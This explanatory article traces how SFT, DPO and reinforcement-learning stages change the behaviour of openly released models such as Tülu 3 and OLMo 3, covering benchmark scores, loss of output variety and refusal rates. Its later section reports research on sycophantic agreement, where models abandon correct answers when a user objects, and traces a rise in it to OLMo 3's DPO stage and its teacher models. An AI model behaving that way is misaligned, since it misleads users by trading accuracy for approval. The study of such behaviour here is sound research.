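OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report showed that the model's probabilities matched its accuracy less well after post-training. The researchers later added a caveat accepting this as an example of RLHF lowering entropy.

### Three models that are not three stages

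davinci belongs to an earlier generation than text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, so the three are not the base, SFT and RLHF checkpoints of one lineage. Using code-davinci-002 as the base model instead solves that problem. The mistake may have mattered little for the random-number test, because janus had found that the two base models gave similar numbers. It could matter more for poetry or stories, since code-davinci-002 had trained on different data.

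The step from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 is harder to reconstruct. OpenAI called text-davinci-003 an improvement on text-davinci-002, but did not say that it had started RLHF from text-davinci-002's weights. It may have used a separate SFT model as the starting point. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* quotes Leike as describing text-davinci-003 as largely equivalent to the InstructGPT models but not identical, without specifying the differences. OpenAI also warned in its index that it generally used the best data available at the time, so models trained by different methods may differ in their data too.

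In the earlier notation, subtracting text-davinci-002's entropy from text-davinci-003's gives P − S only if text-davinci-002 was the SFT checkpoint for text-davinci-003. Otherwise the difference mixes the effect of RLHF with that of different examples and perhaps a different starting model. Text-davinci-003 has no preference for 97, so RLHF need not leave a model with that habit, but we can't tell whether RLHF removed the habit or the model never had it. Researchers could measure the loss of variety at each stage only in lineages with a public SFT checkpoint, such as OLMo 3.

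## Tülu 3 and OLMo: models published after every stage

Since November 2024, Ai2, a nonprofit in Seattle, has published a model after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR for the Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 families. It has also published the data and code for each stage. Outsiders can therefore test a behavior before and after every stage, which nobody outside OpenAI could do for text-davinci-003. They can also look up which examples Ai2 used in that stage.

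### What Ai2 published

Tülu 3, which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, came first. Ai2 released 8B and 70B models, then added a 405B model. The 405B model is nearly six times the size of the largest models in the earlier table of releases. Ai2 published the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints for all three sizes. Lambert and colleagues also released an 8B reward model, which the three sizes share.

The SFT data are the same for every size, but the DPO data differ because they depend partly on each size's SFT checkpoint. To make the answer pairs for DPO, the team collected answers from that checkpoint and from other models, and GPT-4o rated them.

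The DPO formula also differed a little from the standard one. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so a long answer can shift the result more than a short one simply because it is long. Tülu 3 corrects for this by dividing by length. If the chosen answer c has m tokens and the rejected answer r has n, training maximizes

log σ( (β/m) log [p(c)/q(c)] − (β/n) log [p(r)/q(r)] )

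where p and q are again the probabilities from the model in training and from the SFT checkpoint. Anyone who wants to repeat the stage needs this detail as well as the pairs, and Ai2's training code includes it. Ai2 also published its evaluation code and the tool it used to remove test questions from the training data.

Ai2 released OLMo 2 the same month. It had pretrained these base models itself, so it could publish the pretraining and midtraining data, the training logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints, which Tülu 3 lacked. It also published the SFT, DPO and final models.

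OLMo 3 followed on November 20, 2025, with models of 7 and 32 billion weights. Ettinger and colleagues described it as releasing the whole "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint and dataset behind a model. On December 12 they added OLMo 3.1, which includes the first 32B chat model in the series and a 32B reasoning model trained with more reinforcement learning.

### How the OLMo 3 branches connect

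OLMo 3 has three branches. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, Instruct models answer directly, and RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO altogether. The branches connect like this:

```
OLMo 3 base
 ├─ Think-SFT ─ Think-DPO ─ Think (RLVR) ─ 3.1 Think (32B, longer RLVR)
 │     └─ Instruct-SFT ─ Instruct-DPO ─ Instruct (RLVR)
 └─ RL-Zero (7B, RLVR only)
```

Ai2 started SFT for the Instruct branch from the Think-SFT checkpoint rather than the base model. An Instruct model has therefore gone through two rounds of SFT, the first on more than two million examples with written reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues made the Think-SFT checkpoint by averaging the weights of two checkpoints they had trained at different learning rates.

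On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 7B Think-SFT model scored 94.4. A second round of SFT then trained it to answer without the long reasoning, and the resulting Instruct-SFT model scored only 65.1. DPO raised the score to 79.6, and RLVR raised it to 87.3. Part of this 22-point gain may be the recovery of mathematical skill the model had learned before the second round of SFT. A reader who assumed that Instruct-SFT was trained directly from the base model would credit DPO and RLVR with teaching all of it.

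Average scores on Ai2's safety tests moved the other way, rising from 65.8 for the 7B Think-SFT model to 89.5 for the Instruct-SFT model. Subtracting the base model's score from 89.5 would give the combined effect of both rounds, although most of the difference between the two SFT checkpoints must come from the second round.

The RL-Zero branch tests how much reinforcement learning can do with a base model alone. Ettinger and colleagues released versions for mathematics, programming, instruction-following and general chat, plus one for a mix of these. They removed RL prompts that overlapped with the pretraining and midtraining data, because a model that has already seen a problem can appear to learn it from almost any reward.

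### Scores after each stage

The table gives results for the 8B Tülu 3 model, from Lambert and colleagues, and the 7B OLMo 3 Instruct model, from Ettinger and colleagues. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and PopQA consists of factual questions, many about obscure people and things. Ettinger and colleagues did not include TruthfulQA in their main tests.

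| Test | Tülu 3 SFT | Tülu 3 DPO | Tülu 3 final | OLMo 3 SFT | OLMo 3 DPO | OLMo 3 final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following (IFEval) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 46.8 | 56.1 | 55.0 | – | – | – |
| Factual recall (PopQA) | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
| Safety (average) | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |

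Scores can be compared within each model family but not between the two. Many of the Tülu 3 test prompts included worked examples (15 for PopQA), while the OLMo 3 test prompts included none.

Tülu 3's safety score reached 93.1 after SFT. DPO then lowered it by 5.9 points and RLVR by another 1.7, leaving the final model at 85.5. The 70B and 405B versions also lost safety points in DPO, 5.4 and 2.2 respectively. Someone with only the base and final models would miss this decline. The base model would probably score well below 85.5, because it has had little training to refuse harmful requests, so they would conclude, probably correctly, that post-training had made the model safer. But they might well credit preference training, since, as Ettinger and colleagues note, earlier work treated it mainly as a way to align models with human values.

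The rating criteria are a plausible cause of the loss, since GPT-4o rated qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, none of which directly rewards a refusal. Testing this would require new ratings and another DPO run. A shortage of safety prompts is an unlikely explanation, because by Lambert and colleagues' counts these prompts made up about 12 percent of the SFT set and about 15 percent of the DPO pool.

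OLMo 3's PopQA score rises at one stage and falls at the next. DPO added 4.2 points and RLVR took away 6.6, so

F − B = (S − B) + 4.2 − 6.6 = (S − B) − 2.4

If the base model had also scored 16.5 (a number invented for this example), a reader with only the base and final models would report that post-training had slightly weakened the model's recall of facts. They would not know that one stage had raised the score by a quarter and the next had more than reversed that gain. If they wanted to prevent the loss, they would have no reason to check the reinforcement learning data before the SFT data.

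The pattern is unlikely to be noise. The 7B Instruct scores are averages of three runs, and PopQA varies by only about 0.16 points between runs. DPO also raised the score by about four or five points in both Think models and the 32B Instruct model, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by between one and five. It is less clear what the change means, because the scoring appears to accept any answer that contains the expected name. A model that mentions more candidates could therefore score higher without knowing more.

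A stage's effect can also reverse with model size. DPO raised Tülu 3's MATH score by 10.5 points at 8B and by 8.6 at 70B, but at 405B it lowered the score from 63.4 to 59.9. RLVR then raised it to 67.3. A researcher who had intermediate checkpoints for only the two smaller models, and assumed the largest followed the same pattern, would have credited DPO with a gain that came from RLVR.

Some of the gains on IFEval come from training on the kinds of constraint it tests. Lambert and colleagues generated SFT examples for 25 of IFEval's constraint types, and OLMo 3's reinforcement learning prompts also drew on its constraints. IFBench uses constraints that the OLMo 3 team kept out of training. OLMo 3 7B Instruct scored 27.4 on IFBench after SFT, 29.3 after DPO and 32.3 at the end, so some of the skill carries over to new constraints.

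Even when every stage is published, the boundaries between stages can be arbitrary. The first 32B Think model stopped after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, and the 3.1 version continued to 2,300. Ettinger and colleagues ended the longer run for lack of computing power, before the scores had leveled off. During the extra steps, the safety average rose from 68.8 to 83.6, far more than in any earlier stage of that model. Yet the team lists only mathematics, programming, instruction-following and general chat prompts, with no separate safety set. Perhaps some of the chat prompts were harmful requests and the judge model rewarded refusals. The team had also dropped the KL penalty, so the method limited each update but had no term to keep the model near its DPO checkpoint as updates accumulated.

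### Changes inside the model, and quirks

Benchmarks are not the only thing researchers can measure at each stage. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) examined Tülu 3.1, an 8B version for which Ai2 redid the RLVR stage with a different algorithm. The study looked at the vectors, or long lists of numbers, that a model computes internally for each text. Across many texts, these vectors may vary in a great many directions or mostly in a few. If pᵢ is the share of the variation that lies along direction i, the effective dimension is

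D = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

D is 100 when the variation is spread evenly over 100 directions, but only about 2.2 when one direction has 90 percent of it and the other 99 share the rest.

The effective dimension rose during SFT and DPO and fell during RLVR. Comparing only the base and final models would hide this reversal between DPO and reinforcement learning, which most people group together as "alignment training". The study links the fall under RLVR to less varied answers. These results cover only one lineage at one size, and a change in effective dimension doesn't show which behavior changed with it.

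*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) used the Tülu 3 checkpoints to track quirks that a model learns from its SFT data. Developers assemble these data from separate sets, or chunks, each made for one purpose. In Tülu 3, GPT-4o wrote the solutions to about 220,000 generated mathematics problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the programs for about 35,000 generated Python tasks. If the prompts in a chunk share an incidental feature, such as a turn of phrase, the model may learn to answer in that chunk's style whenever the feature appears, even when the question is about something else.

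Quirks of this kind persisted after SFT. Some grew in later stages and others shrank, without a clear pattern, so someone who has only the final model can't infer how strong a quirk was after SFT. DPO and RLVR also can't be relied on to remove these quirks when nobody has targeted them.

### What the data and code add

Checkpoints show when a quirk appeared, but finding its cause usually requires the training data. Ai2's OLMoTrace tool searches that data for long word sequences that also occur in a model's answer. The Decoder's *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data* reports that the tool traced one model's wrong answer about its own knowledge cutoff to fine-tuning examples. The tool finds only exact matches, so it would miss a habit learned from thousands of differently worded examples. A match also doesn't prove cause, since the model might have given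 the same answer without that document.

The stronger test is to retrain the stage with one thing changed. Ettinger and colleagues did this while choosing the SFT data for the Think models. They started from an OLMo 2 checkpoint and a core of 100,000 reasoning examples, then added up to 100,000 examples from one category at a time. Adding instruction-following examples raised the IFEval score from 35.7 to 70.4, but a programming score fell from 35.4 to 25.0. Adding safety examples raised AlpacaEval, the test of chat quality, from 19.0 to 33.0. Each run used more data than the core alone, so some of the gains may come from quantity, though the fall in programming is harder to explain that way.

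They also varied the data for reinforcement learning. When the model trained only on checkable instructions, its AlpacaEval score fell as its IFEval score rose. With a mix of domains, including chat answers graded by another model, IFEval rose about as much without the same drop in AlpacaEval. The damage to chat quality therefore depended on which prompts were missing from the training data, though the first run alone could have suggested that RLVR causes it in general.

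Such reruns cost more at some stages than at others. Ettinger and colleagues needed about 15 days for the 7B Think model's reinforcement learning, and six after they improved the software. The extension that produced the 32B OLMo 3.1 Think model took 21 days on 224 processors, or about 113,000 processor-hours. At the team's estimate of $2 per processor-hour, repeating it would cost roughly $226,000, more than most university groups could spend to check one explanation.

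If a researcher removes part of Tülu 3's SFT data and retrains, the published DPO pairs will still contain answers from the old SFT checkpoint. Reusing those pairs could teach the new model the behavior that the removed data had taught. Generating new pairs avoids this, but it means changing the SFT data and the preference data at the same time.

### What stays hidden

Tülu 3 starts from Llama 3.1, and Meta hasn't published that model's pretraining data, so a behavior already present in the base model can't be traced any further back. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 don't have this limit because their pretraining data is public.

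All three families, however, depend on teacher models whose training histories are mostly closed. For the OLMo 3 Think models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 wrote much of the SFT data. Qwen3 32B supplied the preferred answers for DPO and graded the open-ended chat answers in reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Alibaba has not released a base model for Qwen3 32B, so outsiders cannot make even a crude comparison of that model before and after post-training.

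Before training, the team filtered out answers that named other developers, repeated themselves excessively, contained many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values in the reasoning. These filters catch traits that someone thought to look for. If a subtler habit gets through, OLMo 3's checkpoints and data can show which stage and which teacher it came from, but not how the teacher acquired it.

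### Newer releases

Ai2 has published checkpoints for fewer stages since OLMo 3.1. Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (March 5, 2026) presents Olmo Hybrid, which combines a transformer design with a recurrent one. Its model card, *OLMo Hybrid 7B*, lists SFT checkpoints for a Think and an Instruct version, but a DPO checkpoint only for Instruct and no RLVR model for either. Since Olmo Hybrid and OLMo 3 share much of their recipe, researchers can compare the two to test whether the stages up to DPO have the same effect on a different architecture.

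The newest text models, five small ones with up to 2.7 billion weights, date from November 30, 2026. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* counts 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, all from pretraining, midtraining and the extension to long texts. Researchers can use them for very fine comparisons of these stages, but to compare later stages they would have to run SFT and preference training themselves, which is practical with models this small.

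Two days later Ai2 released MolmoWeb 2, an agent that operates a web browser, in three sizes. Ai2 trained it with two stages of SFT, the second including examples of refusing harmful tasks, and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded success at ordinary tasks. Mynavi News' *Ai2、ブラウザ操作AI「MolmoWeb 2」公開 有害な依頼を断る判断を学習、拒否率95.5％* (2026) reports that the 9B model refused 93.7 percent of harmful requests after SFT and 88.9 percent after reinforcement learning, while the 27B model stayed at 95.5 percent. As with Tülu 3, a later stage with another goal reduced the refusals that SFT had taught, though here only in the smaller model. These rates may overstate how reliably both models refuse, because Ai2 generated the training examples to resemble the requests in the test.

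It is uncertain how many more complete lineages Ai2 will publish. In March 2026, Microsoft hired several of its senior researchers, including Hanna Hajishirzi, who led OLMo. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* links the departures to funding, since Ai2's main backer now prefers applied projects to building large open models. Ai2 has continued to release open models, but OLMo 3.1 is still its latest text model with published SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints.

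## Loss of output variety in OLMo 3

A base model's answers to a repeated question usually vary more than those of the chat model trained from it. In 2022, people blamed RLHF for the repetitive answers of text-davinci-002, but OpenAI had not trained that model with RLHF. Researchers have since measured variety after each training stage in public model lineages, but they have named different stages as the main cause of its loss. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used OLMo 3 to investigate why, and argue in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the stage at which variety falls depends on the training data as well as the method.

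### Earlier claims

Karouzos and colleagues list three earlier attributions: DPO in story writing, the reward step in creative tasks, and SFT in reasoning.

The claim about DPO comes from *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025). They had each model write 50 stories for each of 53 prompts from a Reddit writing forum. In the 7B versions of OLMo and OLMo 2, SFT and DPO both reduced variety, while RLVR had little effect. DPO reduced recall much more than SFT did. Recall is the share of human-written stories that fall within the range of the model's own.

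*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, the source for the claim about the reward step, is more cautious than that claim. It distinguishes variety in next-token predictions from variety in complete outputs, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

For reasoning, *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) used Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. As SFT improved the first attempt (Pass@1), Pass@k fell quickly, and reinforcement learning (RL) did not restore it. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) disputes that this collapse is general. In its comparison of RL-trained models with their starting points, Pass@5 and Pass@10 mostly rose along with Pass@1.

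Even studies of the same model disagree. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, while OLMo 2 models wrote stories. In the 7B model, SFT reduced it by 42.3 percent and DPO by 20.5 percent, whereas Peeperkorn and colleagues found that DPO caused the larger loss on recall. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, tested how well a base model could predict one answer after reading the others. By their measure, OLMo 2 7B lost variety at every stage, including RLVR. Researchers with access to the SFT checkpoint can therefore still reach different conclusions, depending on what they mean by variety.

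### Sixteen answers to each prompt

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 OLMo 3 checkpoints, each with 7 billion weights: the base model, three Think models, three Instruct models and six RL-Zero models. The 15 tasks included summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and questions on contested topics. Each model generated 16 answers to every prompt, and most tasks had about 500 prompts. The team removed the Think models' written reasoning before scoring, so the results cover only final answers.

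Their main measure uses an embedding model, which gives answers with similar meanings lists of numbers that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Sixteen answers form 120 pairs, and the variety score is

D = 1 − (average cosine similarity of the 120 pairs)

A score of 0 means that the embedding model detects no difference in meaning between the answers. D averaged 0.32 across the tasks for the base model, 0.12 for the final Think model and 0.11 for the final Instruct model.

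The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers, which fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8 out of a possible 16. The score makes the result easier to picture but doesn't confirm it independently, because it is calculated from those similarities.

The other two measures give a different impression. One counts distinct words and short phrases, with a correction for length. For stories, it rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while D fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories used more varied wording but had more similar content, so someone using only this measure would conclude that post-training had increased variety. The base model tends to repeat itself, which may explain part of the rise.

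The last measure uses a classifier to judge whether answers imply or contradict one another. A score above 1 means contradictions are more common. On contested questions, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. The Think model's answers still contradicted one another, though the score doesn't show whether this reflects a range of opinions or incoherence.

### Similar endpoints, different paths

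The table shows how D changed at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Branch | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think lost 62 points between the base and final models, and Instruct lost 66. Almost all of Think's loss came at SFT, while more than a third of Instruct's came at DPO. Without the intermediate checkpoints, an outsider would see only the totals and might reasonably assume that the same process had narrowed both models.

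The SFT figure for Instruct is misleading, however. It compares the Instruct-SFT checkpoint with the base model, but Ai2 trained that checkpoint from Think-SFT. The path that the weights actually took was

100 − 62 + 24 − 23 − 5 = 34

The second round of SFT therefore increased variety by 24 points, and DPO then removed almost all of that gain.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. DPO reduced Instruct's variety more than the combined SFT rounds did on only six of the 15 tasks, although Karouzos and colleagues describe Instruct as collapsing at DPO. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, DPO raised Instruct's variety by 21 points and RLVR then cut it by 37.

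In story writing, Instruct lost 49 points by the end of SFT and only 9 at DPO. The story prompts come from the same Reddit collection that Peeperkorn and colleagues used when they singled out DPO, so the OLMo 3 study does not reproduce their DPO result on the same kind of task. However, the two studies used different models, and Peeperkorn and colleagues also added the first 20 tokens of a human-written story to each prompt.

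RL-Zero kept most of its variety partly because it changed less. Its versions solved 50 to 61 percent of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 93 percent for Think and 80 percent for Instruct. A judge model chose RL-Zero's stories over the base model's only about half the time, but chose Think's and Instruct's more than 97 percent of the time. The amount of variety kept also depended on the reward. Versions trained on instruction-following kept 99 percent of the base model's variety, and those trained on programming kept 88 percent.

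### Two teachers or many

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different paths mainly to the SFT data. Only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, generated the roughly 2.3 million Think examples. If their answers are similar, the student learns a narrow range of responses. The Instruct examples, about 2.2 million, came from more sources, including several generations of OpenAI's GPT models.

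On this account, DPO did little to Think because there was little variety left to remove. DPO also removed a smaller share of the variety left after SFT from Think (about a tenth) than from Instruct (more than a third). The study suggests that when a model's output is already narrow, the chosen and rejected answers are both close to what it would write, so training changes it little.

That explanation needs a direct test, because two Qwen models wrote the answers in the Think pairs, and a narrow SFT checkpoint doesn't make those models' answers more alike. Instruct also had more pairs than Think, about 260,000 compared with 200,000, and they included longer conversations and pairs that a GPT model had judged. Instruct may have lost more variety at DPO because of its starting checkpoint, its pairs or both.

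RLVR's opposite effects on Think and Instruct are weaker evidence, because Ai2 published one training run for each stage, and changes of four or five points might not recur in another run. Karouzos and colleagues propose that Think's output variety had reached its minimum and could only recover, while Instruct still had variety to lose.

### Answering without visible reasoning

The Think models' written-reasoning format might also affect variety. To test this, the team began each Think reply with an empty reasoning block, which made the model answer directly. Accuracy fell from 93 to 75 percent on GSM8K and from 88 to 56 percent on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The team reports that variety did not recover and concludes that the loss is in the weights, not the format.

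Their detailed scores support this for most tasks but not for summaries. The table gives D for five of the tasks.

| Task | Base | Think-SFT | Think-SFT without reasoning | Instruct-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.168 | 0.293 | 0.268 |
| Summaries of news (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.083 | 0.249 | 0.223 |
| Summaries of news (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.282 |
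| TruthfulQA | 0.353 | 0.119 | 0.106 | 0.327 |
| Algebra (MATH) | 0.146 | 0.054 | 0.066 | 0.132 |

On the first two tasks, removing the reasoning made Think-SFT's summaries more varied than Instruct-SFT's. Format alone could therefore explain the gap between the two checkpoints on these tasks, without any effect from the teachers. On TruthfulQA and algebra, removing the reasoning barely changed the score, so format can't explain the gap there.

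The final Think model shows the same split between summary tasks and other tasks. Turning off reasoning roughly doubled its variety on the first two summary tasks and raised it by 80 percent on the third, but the average across the other 12 tasks stayed at 0.118. The extra variety may include bad summaries, since the judge model preferred the Think model's CNN/DailyMail summaries to the reference summaries 98 percent of the time with reasoning and only 50 percent without.

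Karouzos and colleagues also claim that changes at inference time, when the final model writes its answers, can't fix the problem alone. Peeperkorn and colleagues had already found a partial remedy of this kind. For each token, their method averages the log-probabilities from the final model and its base model, using only tokens that have a high probability under the final model. It modestly increased variety in four of the five models they tested and kept quality about the same. The method requires the base model, so it doesn't help with closed products.

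### Fewer mistakes or fewer alternatives

Variety can fall because a model improves. If a base model gets half its answers wrong in many different ways, a model that stops making those mistakes will give less varied answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore calculated D twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once for all 16 answers and once for only the correct ones.

On HumanEval, the base model's variety score was 0.411 for all answers but only 0.123 for correct ones, because most of its variety came from programs that didn't work. The final Instruct model scored 0.093 and 0.091. The team calculated that less than 10 percent of the loss on HumanEval was a real narrowing among correct answers, compared with 57 to 64 percent in mathematics and 83 percent on IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions.

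These percentages are approximate because D for correct answers can only be computed on prompts with at least two correct answers. A weak model has fewer such prompts, and they are probably the easier ones, so the percentages may compare the base and final models on different problems.

Variety among correct answers affects how much a user gains by asking several times and taking the most common answer. On algebra problems, RL-Zero-Math and the final Think model without reasoning were both right about 49 percent of the time on the first attempt, but RL-Zero-Math's correct answers were about twice as varied. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised RL-Zero-Math's accuracy by about 15 points and the Think model's by 7.

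A model can lose variety and still solve more problems. The first round of SFT cut variety on geometry problems by 46 percent, but Pass@16 rose from 50.3 to 59.5. On algebra problems, Pass@16 rose from 75.6 to 78.8. Dang and colleagues observed a collapse at SFT that does not appear here with 16 attempts, though it might with many more.

### Tests the released checkpoints allow

The comparison between Think and Instruct can't isolate the effect of the number of teachers, because the two SFT checkpoints also differ in the subjects of their examples, whether those examples include written reasoning, and the weights from which training started. Ai2 published the base model and both datasets, so a researcher could test the effect of the starting weights by training the base model directly on the Instruct examples. If the result kept about 62 percent of the base model's variety, as Instruct-SFT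 did, starting from Think-SFT probably mattered little. If it kept much more, part of the Instruct branch's loss of variety came from starting from Think-SFT.

Testing the effect of the teachers would require new datasets with the same prompts and number of examples, but with answers from one, two or many models. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) ran a similar test on Alibaba's Qwen3 1.7B. After identical reinforcement learning, every version with two to five teachers outscored the single-teacher version on unfamiliar mathematics problems. This supports the advice to use more teachers, but the study had only one training run per condition and measured success over repeated attempts, not how similar the answers were.

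A researcher could run DPO on each SFT checkpoint with the other branch's pairs. If Think-SFT still lost little variety with the Instruct pairs, the starting checkpoint would be the better explanation. The pairs would need some adapting, because only the Think pairs contain reasoning.

Researchers could address other doubts just by drawing new samples from the existing checkpoints. The team used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, so the model chose only from the most likely tokens that together held 95 percent of the probability. Suppose a model gives one token a 90 percent probability and another 10 percent. At a temperature of 0.6, these become about 97.5 and 2.5 percent, and the top-p rule then excludes the second token. The settings can therefore hide alternatives that a model still has. The team checked the base model at a temperature of 1.0, where D was 0.37 instead of 0.32,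 but did not report the same check for the post-trained models.

The chat template, the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's, may also affect output variety. Peeperkorn and colleagues found that post-trained models usually wrote less varied stories with the template than with a plain text prompt. *The Price of Format* also reports that template markers make a model's answers less varied, even at high temperatures. Testing the OLMo 3 SFT checkpoints with and without the template would show how much of the apparent loss of variety from SFT depends on it.

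The result also depends on model size. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, the 13B OLMo 2 model reversed the 7B result, losing 14.9 percent of its branching factor at SFT and 25.6 percent at DPO. Researchers could repeat the OLMo 3 measurements on the published 32B checkpoints without any training. They could also study models from outside Ai2. *Beyond Surface Alignment* examined a lineage from the RLHFlow project, in which SFT caused the largest fall, from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO and a standard RLHF method caused similar further losses.

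The checkpoints that Ai2 saved during SFT of OLMo 3.1 could show whether variety disappears early or late in the stage. Averaging the weights of early and late checkpoints may also remedy the loss. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) did this with SFT checkpoints and improved both Pass@1 and Pass@k on mathematics problems.

New measures could change the result again. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* calls embedding scores superficial and instead examines how stories open and how their emotions develop. It finds that both became less varied even when training used methods meant to preserve variety. Researchers can apply such measures to every OLMo 3 checkpoint.

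## Sycophantic agreement in OLMo 3 and Tülu 3

Karouzos and colleagues suspected that OLMo 3's teacher models had narrowed its answers, but they did not retrain the model to check. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, retrained it to study a different behavior, sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. This is one form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or go along with what they believe. They traced a rise in sycophantic agreement to OLMo 3's DPO stage, and then to the models that wrote the DPO answers.

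### The test

The model first answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on 57 subjects. The user then objects, and the model answers again. Blank and colleagues used 11 objections, ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." None of them names another answer. The sycophantic agreement rate is the share of second answers that are wrong, averaged over 1,000 questions and all 11 objections.

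All 49 models in the study had answered each of these questions correctly the first time, so differences in knowledge can't explain differences in the rate. But this requirement left only easy questions, 1,032 of the 14,042 in the test, because even the weakest models had to get them right.

### The same stage, opposite changes

The table gives the rates in percent. The last two columns come from six further objections in which the user names a specific wrong answer.

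| Checkpoint | OLMo 3 7B Instruct | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 3, wrong answer named | Tülu 3, wrong answer named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.5 | 11.4 | 97.5 | 71.4 |
| DPO | 31.6 | 7.0 | 96.7 | 61.2 |
| Final (RLVR) | 33.0 | 5.3 | 94.5 | 65.7 |

After SFT, both models gave in to a bare objection about equally often. DPO then more than doubled OLMo 3's rate and lowered Tülu 3's by more than a third, so its effect on Tülu 3 did not generalize to OLMo 3. The effect of a DPO stage can also depend on the answer pairs and the starting checkpoint, not just the training method.

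OLMo 3's rate increased for 10 of the 11 objections and stayed at zero for the other, so the overall rise doesn't come from one odd prompt. The size of the increase depended on the kind of objection. For the six objections in which the user named a wrong answer, the SFT checkpoint already gave in almost every time, which left little room for an increase. A researcher who used only those six would have concluded that DPO had no effect.

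Blank and colleagues did not test the base models, so their figures can't show what SFT contributed. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) partly fill this gap for Tülu 3 in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They sorted questions by how strongly each model favored its own answer, then objected to that answer without suggesting a different one. Llama 3.1's base model abandoned at most about 20 percent of its correct answers at any level of certainty. Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint gave in more often than the base model at every level, and DPO then lowered the rate. Tülu 3 therefore seems to have acquired the tendency to give in during SFT and partly lost it during DPO.

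### Delta learning

OLMo 3 Instruct's preference data contain two main parts of about 125,000 pairs each. In one, Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. In the other, GPT-4.1 selected the chosen and rejected answers from a pool written by 23 open models. Blank and colleagues reran DPO on the SFT checkpoint with each part alone. The GPT-judged pairs raised the rate of sycophantic agreement from 12.5 to 21.1 percent, while the Qwen pairs raised it to 38.1 percent, above the rate of the official DPO checkpoint. (The 38.1 figure is from the study's detailed results; its main text gives 35.) The two parts are about the same size, so the difference can't be due to the quantity of data.

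The Qwen pairs follow a method called delta learning. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposed that preference training can improve a model through the difference between two answers, even if the model could already write something as good as either one. In a simple test, answers from Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.9 sections with bold headings before training.

| Training | Average number of sections |
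|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 sections chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

After SFT made the model's outputs more like its training examples, DPO trained it to use more sections. It ended up using far more than anything in the data, with nearly every word turned into a heading.

Geng and colleagues also applied the method to Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint, using chosen answers from a 3B Qwen model and rejected answers from a 1.5B one. The resulting model matched the official Tülu 3 on average across 11 benchmarks. The gains may be less general than this suggests. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), training on answers from single pairs of models raised average benchmark scores by less than one point.

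Blank and colleagues suspected that delta learning also passes on unintended traits. On their test, Qwen3 32B agreed sycophantically 13.6 percent of the time and Qwen3 0.6B 0.6 percent. The model trained on pairs of their responses reached 38.1 percent, nearly three times the rate of Qwen3 32B. As with the bold headings, it seems to have learned the direction of the difference between the two models and gone further than either.

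### Changing the teachers

To test this, Blank and colleagues kept the prompts and had other models write the answers. They trained 15 students from the same SFT checkpoint, each on answers from two teachers in one model family. For each pair of teachers they calculated

x = ln(C / R)

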